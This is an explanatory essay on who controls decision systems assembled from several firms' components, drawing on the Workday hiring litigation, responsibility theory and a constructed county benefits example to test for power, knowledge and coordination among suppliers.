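# Who controls a decision system built from several firms' parts

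## Control over a decision system built by many parties

A decision system is software, together with the people and rules around it, that makes or shapes decisions about people or operations. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, public agencies use them to set benefits, and landlords use them to score tenants. The parts often come from several organisations. A model vendor builds a statistical model and supplies it to others, through hosted access or as a file. A data broker collects and sells the records about people that the system uses as input. An integrator combines models, data and software into a product, or installs it for a customer. The deployer uses the product on its own applicants, clients or patients. Researchers call this network of organisations an algorithmic supply chain. Each organisation has some power over what the system does, but it is often unclear whether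 these powers amount to control and, if so, who has it.

A lawsuit over hiring software gives a small example of how two parties can each point to the other when questions of control arise. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him. The plaintiffs later asked the court to make Workday hand over data about people who had applied to its customers. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' data. But some of the third parties that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. On the hiring decisions themselves, Workday says that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", according to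 ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The judge used "control" in a narrow sense, the legal right to obtain documents on demand, and her order did not settle who controls the ranking of applicants.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands". He observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and he argued for judging individuals by a causal criterion and a volitional one.

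Thompson (2017) later explained the two criteria more fully in *Designing Responsibility*. A person meets the causal criterion if the outcome would not have happened without their act or omission. Taken strictly, this excuses everyone in an organisation with interchangeable staff, since each person can say that someone else would have done the same. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to step in. A person meets the volitional criterion if they could have done otherwise, and ignorance and compulsion can be excuses. But an executive who did not foresee a particular subordinate's mistake is still at fault if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

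Thompson holds individuals responsible as far as he can, but finds that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis exceeds the sum of their mistakes. He therefore turns to the people who designed the organisation, where he finds a problem that matters a great deal for decision systems. Some designers may have known about a defect but lacked the power to fix it, while others may have had the power but not known about the defect (though he thinks they usually should have).

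Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposes appointing overseers who are independent, know the organisation well, and must answer for monitoring its structure. He concedes the irony that this adds more people to a system in which responsibility is already spread among many. The remedy also depends on investigators identifying specific faults. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for writing that "information was not shared", which leaves unclear which office to redesign.

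In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum carried the problem over to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She worried that software would cause more and more harm for which nobody would answer, and she described four barriers to accountability. She revisited them with Cooper, Laufer and others in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which restates each barrier and examines how machine learning has affected it.

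Nissenbaum took the idea of "many hands" from Thompson and described it as a barrier to accountability in computing. Inside a software company, nobody is responsible for every development decision. Separate groups write separate modules, and some modules come from outside the company. The finished program also depends on other programs and on hardware that may be at fault. The 2011 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the faulty work is typically a programmer's or designer's, while the act that immediately caused the harm is typically a user's. In such cases, no one person both did the faulty work and immediately caused the harm.

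The remaining three barriers concern excuses that software makes available. Makers can describe errors as bugs, an unavoidable hazard of any large program. People can blame the computer, which ends the inquiry early. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but intends nothing. Software firms also enjoy ownership without liability, claiming strong property rights in their products while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

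Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has made most of this worse. Firms now reuse whole trained models as well as code. A foundation model, a general-purpose model that many other firms adapt or build products on, is already the work of many people before it becomes one component in another firm's product. Blaming bugs has also become a more plausible excuse, because some error is inherent in statistical prediction. Suppose a system for detecting tumours has a tested accuracy of 94%. When it misses a tumour, its developers can truthfully say that it is performing as expected, but that answer leaves out the fact that people decided 94% was good enough.

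Researchers disagree about how far anyone can trace what caused a harm through such a chain afterwards. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through reused models as a technical challenge that researchers can address. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh are more pessimistic, according to a review on the law site Jotwell. They argue that a supply chain may involve different data and different firms each time it runs, so it may be impossible to identify which organisation, or which combination of them, caused a given output. Both positions could be right, since the first concerns a model's development and the second a shifting set of live services. Judging control is easier than tracing causes, because contracts, access rights and settings show a good deal about who could have acted, even where no one can reconstruct why the system produced a particular score.

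### Where responsibility and control part ways

Responsibility after a harm is about who should answer for the outcome, while control is about who can bring outcomes into line with a purpose. People usually hold someone responsible only if she had some control over what happened. The philosopher Andreas Matthias used this connection to argue, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises, that as technologies grow more complex and people can intervene in them less directly, there is less ground for holding those people responsible, and a "responsibility gap" opens. But in practice blame often falls on a party other than the one with control.

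Blame can fall on a party that could not control the system. Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems and coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a position that absorbs blame when automation fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Autopilot, where the claim that a driver misused the system can hide an unclear interface or a misleading account of what the feature does. A recruiter who works from a ranked list, and cannot find out why it has that order, is in a similar position when a rejected applicant complains. Such people usually have some power, though. According to an essay on AIhub, their daily corrections prevent most failures, but the AI gets the credit. They may well be able to catch individual mistakes but lack the other powers.

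The reverse case, in which a vendor has control but avoids accountability, gets less attention. A vendor can change the model that scores every applicant, disclaim liability in its terms of service and refuse independent audits on grounds of trade secrecy. Software makers have long replied that they cannot control how customers use their products. This is often true, but they still control the products themselves. Workday made a similar argument in a filing of 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company called itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions" under challenge, and said that each customer switches on and configures the tools. If so, customers control the settings, but that does not tell us who controls how the tools score applicants.

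A party can cause an outcome without controlling it. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the order of the training examples produced surprisingly large differences in how well a tumour-detection model performed. Whoever ran the training unintentionally and unknowingly influenced which patients the model would fail.

Legal liability does not settle who controls the system either. Under strict liability, a party must compensate victims even if nobody shows that it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour this rule for harms with many contributors, and would hold liable those best positioned to prevent the harm. I think that is sensible, but someone must first work out who is best positioned, which is a judgement about control.

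### The five components of control

Control over a decision system consists of five powers, which different parties can hold. For example, at some supermarket car parks, cameras read number plates and software sends a charge to drivers who overstay. The supermarket owns the land, a camera firm supplies the software, and a parking company runs the scheme and collects the money.

- Seeing what the system does means being able to find out what it decided, about whom, and how often it was wrong. The parking company can do this if it can check the log of entries and exits against the photographs. A driver who gets a letter sees one decision and nothing of the pattern.
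- Setting aims and thresholds means deciding what the system is for and at what point it acts. A threshold is the score or value above or below which a system recommends or takes an action. In the car park it is the two-hour limit, and the supermarket chooses it.
- Changing the system means altering how it works. If the software keeps reading a zero as the letter O, only the camera firm can repair it.
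- Stopping it means being able to halt its decisions, or their effects, in time to matter. The store manager does this by suspending all charges on a day when snow has trapped cars in their bays.
- Correcting a single decision means reversing one result for one person. A clerk at the parking company cancels the charge for a driver whose car broke down.

None of these powers can replace another. The clerk can cancel wrong charges, but the cameras will go on misreading plates. A manager who can suspend the scheme but never sees the error log has no way to know when she should. Some powers are also much weaker in practice than on paper. If the supermarket can stop the charges only by ending a five-year contract, it will tolerate many misread plates before doing so.

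Contracts often decide who holds which power before anyone installs the system. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the ruling on applicant data in the Workday dispute depended almost entirely on contract language, in particular a clause that gives each customer ownership of its own content. The firm advises employers to negotiate for the power to see their scoring data and the results of any bias testing.

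### Three possible verdicts

Once it is clear who holds each power, there are three possible conclusions. The first is that one party has control. That party need not carry out all five functions itself, as long as the others must follow its instructions. The supermarket would have control if it received the error log every week and could require the camera firm to fix faults and the parking company to cancel charges.

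The parties may instead have joint control, meaning that together they have the power, knowledge and coordination to bring the system's decisions into line with a purpose. In this case the supermarket cannot give orders, but the clerk's cancellations reach the camera firm, the firm repairs the software, and all three agree to suspend charges in the meantime.

It is also possible that nobody controls the whole system, even when every component has a controller and the firms together hold all the powers they need. Suppose the firms in the car park example have the same powers as before, but the clerk cancels charges without telling anyone. The camera firm could repair the fault but does not know about it, while the clerk knows about it but cannot repair it. This is Thompson's split between knowledge and power, here between companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh, as quoted in the review, write that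 each organisation in a supply chain keeps "control over component systems they provide as services to others".

Who has control also depends on which aspect of the system is being considered. The supermarket may have sole control over how long people can park while nobody has control over whether the cameras read plates correctly, so a single answer for the whole system will often mislead. Labelling each firm a "vendor" or a "deployer" can mislead too. Workday sells its hiring tools and, as Maatman and colleagues note, also uses them itself, so it is a vendor to its customers and a deployer to its own applicants.

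Joint control is hardest to distinguish from no control when the parties lack only coordination. On the definition above, nobody had control, because the parties could not in fact correct the charges while only one office knew about the problem. This conclusion may seem harsh if one telephone call from the clerk would have fixed the problem. It does not excuse anyone, however, because Thompson's point about ignorance applies to the managers of all three firms, who should have expected misread plates and could have arranged for someone to report them.

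## Listing the parties and what each supplies

Before anyone can judge who holds which power over a decision system, they need a list of its parts and of the organisations that supply them. A practical way to make one is to take a single decision, such as one refused application, and work backwards through everything that helped to produce it. The list should record five things about each component:

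- What the component does. Components include models, datasets, the software that joins them, the servers, and any setting that someone chose, such as a threshold.
- Who supplies it. If one firm resells another's product, write down both. Record what each firm actually does, and leave legal labels such as those in the EU's AI Act for later.
- Which contract covers it, who signed that contract, and when it ends. Deployers often depend on contracts that they never signed.
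- What data goes to the supplier and what comes back, including anything the supplier keeps.
- Who hosts it, meaning whose machines it runs on and who pays for them.

A list of direct suppliers can leave out firms whose components are in the system. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a company that sells hospitals a tool for finding signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The tool also contains a voice recognition model, which the company bought from another firm so that doctors can dictate comments. The hospital deals with one supplier but relies on models from two developers. Both the company and the hospital process patients' data to train and run the models.

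### Following the data

Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that data flows connect the parties. The firms in a supply chain need not know of each other or share a goal. One firm's output becomes another firm's input, and the result depends on all of them. Even a home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that other people own.

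It is useful to list components as well as firms, because one firm can supply several. Cobbe and colleagues draw a typical chain in which one cloud company appears three times. It rents servers to a firm that offers an AI service, sells its own AI service to another cloud company, and hosts the finished application. A list of firms would name that company once, and a reader could easily miss how much depends on it.

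Tracing one decision may miss some components, because the chain can differ from one run to the next. For example, software that detects a face in a video may send the image to a separate service to identify the person. If there is a match, data may then go to a third system that raises an alert. Tracing only a video with no faces would miss the last two systems, so it makes sense to trace several decisions with different outcomes. Relationships between firms tend to be more stable, since an application usually keeps using the same provider, so the list stays useful for a while.

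The list should include the firms that host the system. A rented server has no influence on who receives a benefit, and the customer could in principle rent another, but the firm that runs it can halt every decision. Cobbe and colleagues would concentrate on the parts that determine outcomes and worry less about those that someone could swap without affecting outcomes, which is too narrow for judging control. Most software libraries don't belong on the list because there are too many. Brown cites an analysis which found that TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit for building models, depended on 97 other modules. A flaw in one such library can crash the programs that rely on it, so a deployer should at least ask its integrator to keep track of them.

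### The accountability horizon

Even a careful deployer will eventually be unable to add to the list. A firm generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a party cannot see the rest of the chain its "accountability horizon".

A model vendor, too, may not know what its customers' customers use the model for, although it may get some idea from its logs. Even a deployer that knows which firm built a model may have no access to it and little information about how that firm trained and tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess the risks reliably.

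*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may not know about a risk that arose earlier. A supplier may keep the information to itself, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not have noticed the risk. Or the risk may come from interactions between several suppliers' components and appear only once the system is in use. A deployer with some bargaining power can insist on seeing confidential information, but a supplier cannot disclose a risk it does not know about. Finding problems caused by interactions requires testing the assembled system.

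David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that people who build modular systems take responsibility only for the components they directly control, and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Widder and Nafus also found that guidelines for responsible AI often assume centralised control, which does not match the engineers' actual roles. These interviews are evidence of how engineers understand their work, not of what they could do, and an engineer who regards a customer's problem as somebody else's business may be the only person able to fix it.

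A deployer who lists the parties by asking each supplier what it is responsible for will probably cover every component but miss the connections between them. It helps to record beside each data flow who checks that one component's output is fit for use by the next. Otherwise the deployer may end up in what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment, in which few records cover the whole chain and each firm can plausibly blame another.

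Some measures would help the parties learn who else is involved. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers could ask customers who they are and what they intend to do, as banks already must, but this would reveal only one or two more steps in the supply chain. Legal rights to information are limited in the same way. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that people have a right to know who received their personal data, but if the company that passed the data on does not know all the recipients, it can give categories of recipient instead of names.

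### Explanations that pass through several firms

A deployer that cannot see its whole supply chain has to rely on what its suppliers tell it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this works for explaining individual decisions. It considers a hiring tool whose maker must explain each applicant's score but cannot inspect the upstream models that process résumés and reference letters. Each supplier explains its own model, and the toolmaker combines the explanations.

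The explanations use a common method that estimates how much a score would change if each input changed slightly. The toolmaker combines them using the chain rule from calculus, multiplying the effects along the chain. For example, if one more year of experience raises the résumé model's score by 0.5 points, and each of those points raises the hiring score by 0.4, then a year of experience adds 0.2 to the hiring score. Suppliers estimate these effects from a limited number of trial inputs, so every estimate contains some error, which carries into the combined result.

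For a straight chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

A^(d−1) × E + B × (1 + A + A² + … + A^(d−2))

Here E is the expected squared error of the explanation from the supplier furthest upstream, and A and B are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the suppliers' estimates are. If A is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Hopkins and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, so a better proof could not remove the exponential growth. The proof assumes that the suppliers' errors are independent and average out to zero, so it does not cover a supplier whose explanations are always wrong in the same direction.

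They then ran simulations in which each model could draw on several others. They trained small neural networks on synthetic data with 12 input features and repeated the simulation 50 times, with 100 test cases each time. For each case they compared the combined explanation with one computed with access to every model. The two differed more as the chain grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. People who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to reverse the result.

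The simulations do not show how large this effect would be in a real hiring product. The toolmaker could avoid it by sending test inputs through the whole chain, but each explanation would need hundreds or thousands of them. Hopkins and colleagues assume that firms would not pay for this unless they had to, so the result matters most where no one requires them to.

### How the form of supply shifts control

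How a part is delivered affects which of the five components of control its supplier keeps. With hosted access, the model runs on machines that the vendor owns or manages, and the customer sends inputs over the internet and receives outputs. The customer decides what to send and what to do with the answers, and can stop using the service, but only the vendor can change the model. According to Cobbe and colleagues, vendors reserve the right in their service agreements to alter or withdraw the service, and smaller customers usually have to accept standard terms.

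An integrator that downloads an open-weight model can run the same version for years and modify it within the terms of the licence. The vendor cannot see how the integrator uses the copy or switch it off. It cannot repair the copy either, so the integrator or the deployer has to find and correct faults. Many firms instead rent access to open-weight models on someone else's servers, and they depend on that host much as other customers depend on a vendor.

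Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of specialised examples. The firm that does it chooses the examples, which gives it some power to change how the model behaves. If it uses the vendor's tuning tools, the adapted model generally still runs under the vendor's control. The base model also limits what fine-tuning can achieve.

Hopkins and colleagues tested this limit with over 10,000 image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. In their photographs, water birds appear mostly against water, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. The background stood in for a sensitive characteristic such as race or sex, and they measured fairness by how much the results differed between backgrounds. They trained base models under several fairness requirements, at various strengths, and then fine-tuned them under separate requirements.

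The stronger the fairness requirement on the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models lost in becoming fair. The requirement chosen for the base model mattered more than the one chosen for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, but this made results worse on other aims. Hopkins and colleagues do not conclude that upstream firms should ignore fairness, since ignoring it would also affect downstream models. The experiment used one dataset of birds and one modest type of network, so it cannot show how strong the constraint would be for a large language model. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that whoever does the fine-tuning controls the result.

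Hopkins and colleagues also formally define "dispersed control". Control over a component is dispersed if firms upstream could change their parts in a way that the component's owner could not reverse by changing its own part. A number, m, sets how many steps up the chain the changes may come from. The test is strict because an irreversible change counts even if it is an improvement. The definition covers only the power to change a system, so a firm that cannot undo a vendor's change may still be able to stop using the model.

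Resale through a cloud provider adds another party that can cut off access. The customer may contract with the cloud company instead of the model vendor, and its data passes through the cloud company's systems. These arrangements change quickly. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's Azure cloud. By 2026, according to records that Cen and colleagues collected, OpenAI was also supplying models through Google Cloud.

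A customer is least likely to know about a model bundled into another product. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. A university could use Amazon's model on its students without dealing with Amazon. IBM has also built OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use to serve clients. The customer may never have decided to buy an AI model, and its only direct power over the model may be to switch the feature off, if the product allows that.

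### What public records can add

Public records can help a deployer identify firms in its supply chain that it could not otherwise see. Cen and colleagues used such records to map the AI industry, starting with 36 large model providers. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for reports of these firms' partnerships, investments, licences and acquisitions. A language model then extracted the relationships described on each page. The dataset draws on over 13,000 documents and includes about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those with few mentions. They checked 50 relationships by hand and found 45 correct in every field and one with the wrong status. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

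Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most ties, but their order depends on the measure. Google had the most direct connections, while NVIDIA had the most organisations within two steps downstream. The researchers also ranked organisations by how far upstream they were, with chip manufacturers and computing firms at the top and government and corporate buyers at the bottom. US federal agencies were close to the bottom of the ranking for models, which suggests that public bodies often buy at the end of a long chain.

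The best-connected 10% of companies had about 80% of the ties between companies. Cen and colleagues convert their concentration score into the number of equally connected firms that would produce the same score. That number is about 18 for computing and hardware, in a network of 740 companies, and about 28 for models, in a network of 1,204. These figures are based on relationships, not sales, and the researchers expect that a revenue-based measure would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed because the equivalent number of equal firms also rose over the period, which on its own would suggest that concentration fell.

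To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues grouped organisations that deal mostly with one another and counted how many partners each organisation had in other groups. The same five companies had the most. The researchers infer that the network is sensitive to a failure at any of them. This is plausible, but the counts do not show how long a customer would need to switch to another supplier.

The map also has many gaps. Firms do not announce every deal, and press releases can overstate the ones they do. Around 80% of the relationships appear in only one document in a given month, so there is often no second source to check them against. When there are several reports, they can disagree. In February 2026 one outlet reported that NVIDIA might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another put the coming deal at about $20 billion. The searches were in English, ran from San Francisco and started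 with large model providers, which also helps explain why those providers look so central. The map probably leaves out small integrators and local data brokers. A deployer can use it to learn more about a model vendor it has already identified, but it will need its own contracts and its integrator's answers to identify the other parties.

### A constructed example: a county's benefits system

Suppose a county uses software to decide which applications for housing benefit to pay at once and which to hold for a caseworker. The county bought the system from an integrator. A hosted language model extracts income figures from scanned payslips, and a data broker supplies records of addresses and jobs. A small scoring model, which the integrator trained on the county's past cases, combines this information into a risk score from 0 to 100. The county holds every application that scores 70 or more.

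| Component | Supplier | Contract | Data sent and returned | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that extracts income from payslips | Model vendor, through the cloud host | Integrator with cloud host | Payslips go out; income figures come back | Cloud host |
| Address and job records | Data broker | Integrator with data broker | Names and birth dates go out; records come back | Data broker |
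| Scoring model and case software | Integrator | County with integrator | Applications and past cases go out; risk scores come back | Cloud host, in the integrator's account |
| Servers and storage | Cloud host | Integrator with cloud host | Applications, payslips and scores go in for storage; the software retrieves them as needed | Cloud host |
| Threshold of 70 | County | None | County enters the number on a settings page | Cloud host, inside the integrator's software |

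The county has signed one contract but depends on four suppliers. It deals directly with the integrator, and can probably learn the names of the data broker and the cloud host by asking. The model vendor is three steps away, behind the cloud host. Cobbe and colleagues would expect the county's knowledge of its suppliers to end at about that point. The integrator is a party to every contract in the table, although it built only the scoring model and the case software.

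The first row would change if the integrator had downloaded an open-weight model. The cloud host would still own the machines, but the model vendor would have no continuing part in the county's decisions. If the model misread payslips, the integrator itself would have to correct it.

The table also makes it easier to notice missing data flows. Suppose the data broker's records still include a job that an applicant left last year. The extra income raises her score to 74, and the system holds her application. A caseworker finds the mistake and releases the payment, but the table has no row for sending the correction to the data broker. The same record could delay her next application, or one in another county. Brown argues that deployers need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. Without one, the county could raise the threshold to 80, but that would let through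 everyone else who scores between 70 and 79 along with this applicant, and it wouldn't correct the record.

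## Testing whether the parties' powers add up to control

Joint control requires power, knowledge and coordination, and a reviewer of the county's benefits system can test for them one at a time. The reviewer first needs an outcome stated precisely enough that people could agree whether it happened. For example, "no eligible applicant waits more than a week because the software misread a payslip" would work, but "the system treats applicants fairly" is too vague. Precise wording also rules out useless ways of achieving the outcome. The county could end all wrongful holds by raising its threshold above 100, but the system would then pay everyone immediately, including people who had hidden a second income.

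The reviewer then asks whether some group of parties can bring about the outcome regardless of what the others do, whether those parties know which action would work, and whether they will take it. Suppose a large local employer redesigns its payslips and prints year-to-date pay where monthly pay used to be. The language model reports the year-to-date figure as monthly income. Risk scores rise for that employer's staff, and the system starts to hold their applications.

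### Power: who can force an outcome

In 2002 the logician Marc Pauly introduced coalition logic, a formal language for reasoning about what groups of agents can bring about. A coalition is any set of agents, from a single agent to all of them. In *Beyond Ability* (2026), the formula ⟨C⟩φ means that "coalition C can ensure φ", where φ is a statement about the outcome. An effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that each coalition can enforce. A coalition can enforce a set if its members can act together to bring about an outcome in that set, whatever everyone else does. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) reports that other logicians later found a gap in one of Pauly's theorems about these functions. The gap arises only with infinitely many outcomes, so it does not affect a case like the county's.

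In practice the reviewer looks for the smallest coalition that can force each outcome.

| Outcome | Smallest coalition | How it would do so |
|---|---|---|
| One held applicant gets paid | County | A caseworker releases the payment |
| The system holds nobody's application | County | It raises the threshold above 100 |
| The software reads the new payslips correctly | Integrator | It adds a step that finds the monthly figure |
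| An outdated job disappears from the broker's records | Data broker | It corrects its own file |
| The same version of the language model runs for two more years | Model vendor and cloud host | Neither replaces or withdraws it |

Taken literally, "however everyone else acts" is a hard condition to meet. The cloud host could switch off the servers, so no coalition without it can force an outcome that needs the software to run. The integrator's entry in the table is correct only if the cloud host keeps its contract. It makes sense to run the test twice, first allowing every action that is physically possible and then only those that contracts and the law permit. Where the two results differ, a party's power depends on others obeying their contracts and the law, and the reviewer should find out what would happen if one of them did not.

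The power test is not very informative when applied to all the parties together. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees describe two friends who agreed to meet but forgot to say where. Their paper *Voids or Fragmentation* notes that the players in such a game can together bring about any outcome. But the friends can still miss each other. Similarly, the county and its suppliers together could almost certainly fix the payslip problem, so if they don't, the cause lies in what they know or whether they act.

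### Knowledge: which fix would work

A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from everything its members know, even if no single member could work it out. In the payslip case, the county's caseworkers notice that many held applicants work for the same employer and earn little. The integrator can see that the incomes extracted for these people jumped in March. Together these observations point to the redesigned payslips as the cause, but neither office could identify it alone.

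Common knowledge requires more, namely that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) gives a simple way to reach it, which is for the members to meet and share everything they know. Suppliers may be unwilling to do this because the information includes trade secrets or applicants' personal data.

A group may know that some fix exists without knowing which one, even after its members pool what they know. Suppose the parties suspect either the payslips or the data broker's job records. If the payslips are at fault, the integrator should read a different figure from them. If the job records are at fault, it should stop using them. One of the two fixes will work, but the parties do not know which, and applying both would be risky because reading a different figure from good payslips would create new errors. *Model-Checking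 an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (2010) defines a group as having a strategy only if the same strategy would succeed in every situation that the members cannot rule out with their combined knowledge, so guessing the right fix does not count.

The reviewer should therefore ask what the parties would know if they met and shared all their information. If the caseworkers' notes and the integrator's logs together identify the cause, a meeting is enough. If the integrator deletes the extracted incomes after scoring each application, none of them has the information, and the integrator needs to start keeping records.

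Practical know-how is harder to combine than facts. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) proves that a group's know-how is not just its members' know-how put together, partly because the actions that each member knows how to take may not be possible in combination. A less formal version of this problem could easily arise in the county. The model vendor knows how to make its model return monthly pay, and the integrator knows how to turn a year-to-date total into a monthly figure by dividing it by the number of months so far. If both make their change in the same week, the software will divide a figure that is already monthly, and applicants will look much poorer than they are.

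Conversely, the parties may be able to carry out a joint plan that none of them understands. *Representing Strategies* (2016) points out that, on a standard definition, a coalition has a joint strategy if each member knows their own part, even if no member could identify the whole. For example, a consultant might write an emergency plan for the benefits system, send each supplier only its own page, and leave. The plan may work well the first time. But once the integrator changes its software, nobody can tell whether the plan still makes sense, so the parties can follow it without being able to correct it.

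Some plans need more than distributed knowledge. In the Two Generals' Problem, two armies must attack at the same time but can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Each confirmation must itself be confirmed, so neither general can be sure that the other will attack. The county's suppliers would face a mild version of this problem if the model vendor had to change its output format at the same moment as the integrator changed the software that reads it. Engineers usually avoid the problem by making the software accept both formats for a few weeks.

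### Coordination: whether the parties will act

Even when the parties know how to fix a problem, they may not all do their part. Suppose a lasting repair of the payslip problem requires the county to send examples, the model vendor to correct its model, the cloud host to offer the corrected version, and the integrator to switch to it. If each does its part with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of a repair is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For a 90% chance of repair, each party would have to do its part with a probability of about 97%.

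The parties' failures may be linked. If one cause, such as a dispute over who pays, stops all of them at once, the chance of a repair could be as high as 90%. If they always fail on different occasions, it could be as low as 60%.

A different problem arises when any one party could do what is needed. Suppose any of the four could investigate the rise in held applications and raise the alarm. All four would benefit, but only the one that investigated would pay for it. A party that expects another to act would rather wait, but if they all wait, they all lose. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

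Let b be the benefit to each party and c the cost to a volunteer. In the symmetric solution, each of N parties waits with the same probability q, chosen so that acting and waiting are equally attractive. Acting is worth b − c. Waiting is worth b unless all the other N − 1 parties also wait, so it is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two are equal when q^(N−1) = c/b, and the probability that nobody acts is then

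q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the cost c is a fifth of the benefit b, each of two parties waits 20% of the time, and the probability that nobody acts is 4%. With four parties, each waits 58% of the time, and the probability that nobody acts is about 12%. This probability approaches 20% as the number of parties grows. Diekmann (1985) emphasises in *Volunteer's Dilemma* that the expected gains are also poor. On average each party ends up with b − c, as if it had volunteered every time.

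These figures are illustrations and should not be used as forecasts. The model assumes that the parties face equal costs and cannot talk to one another, and experiments have not confirmed its prediction that larger groups fail more often. The model also has solutions in which one party always acts and the others rely on it. These depend on everyone knowing which party that is, so naming one in advance can help a lot and takes little effort.

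The remedy depends on whether an action needs every party or only one. A repair that needs every party becomes more likely if fewer have to take part, for instance if the integrator can add its own check without waiting for the model vendor. When any party could raise an alarm, giving one named party the duty to do so makes it more likely that someone will.

In the payslip case, the integrator has the power to correct the error, and the caseworkers have half the knowledge needed to find it. If the caseworkers release payments one by one and tell no one, nobody has control, as with the misread number plates. If a named officer sends their corrections to the integrator every week, and the integrator acts on them, the two have joint control over this outcome.

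### Whether a supply chain can be a group agent

Asking what "the supply chain" controls treats the parties as a single body. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a test for when this is justified. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has goals, forms beliefs about its surroundings, and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. A company or a court can meet this standard.

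List and Pettit base part of their case on a voting puzzle that Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. Suppose a county committee of three must suspend the benefits system if the software often misreads payslips, the errors delay payments, and caseworkers could do the work by hand. Each member rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose suspension. But each claim gets two yes votes, so a committee that follows its majority answers must suspend the system. The group has reached a decision that none of its members supports, which is why List and Pettit think the group's views are not just the sum of its members' views.

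This committee might be a group agent, but the county and its four suppliers are not, because they have no procedure for reaching a common view and some of them may not know that the others exist. List and Pettit also treat a group as responsible only if it can control which option it takes, and a chain that fails the coordination test cannot. The parties could become a group agent by setting up a board that receives all their reports and can instruct each of them. A shared mailing list would improve their knowledge but would not make them a group agent.

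### Whether anyone is responsible when nobody has control

Philosophers disagree about how often a harm leaves nobody to answer for it. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) uses climate change as its example and defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. The later book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by van de Poel, Royakkers, Zwart and others, narrows the definition to cases where it is reasonable to hold a collective responsible for an outcome but not any of the individuals in it. If the county's suppliers do not form a collective that could bear responsibility, a harm they cause together may fall outside the book's definition, and there would be no collective to answer for it either.

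Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, say that Thompson and Pettit were "too quick" to conclude that in some cases no individual is responsible. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they judge individuals' responsibility by criteria much like Thompson's causal and volitional ones.

On their version of the causal criterion, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The volitional criterion requires that a person had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to the harm, though she need not have been able to prevent it. An integrator that never checked whether extracted incomes were plausible could therefore be responsible for wrongful holds even if it did not control the system.

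Braham and van Hees still accept that there can be a "responsibility void", an outcome for which no individual is responsible. The two friends who failed to meet are one example, since neither had any option that made a meeting more likely. Two suppliers that each change a date format on the same night to match the other's are in much the same position.

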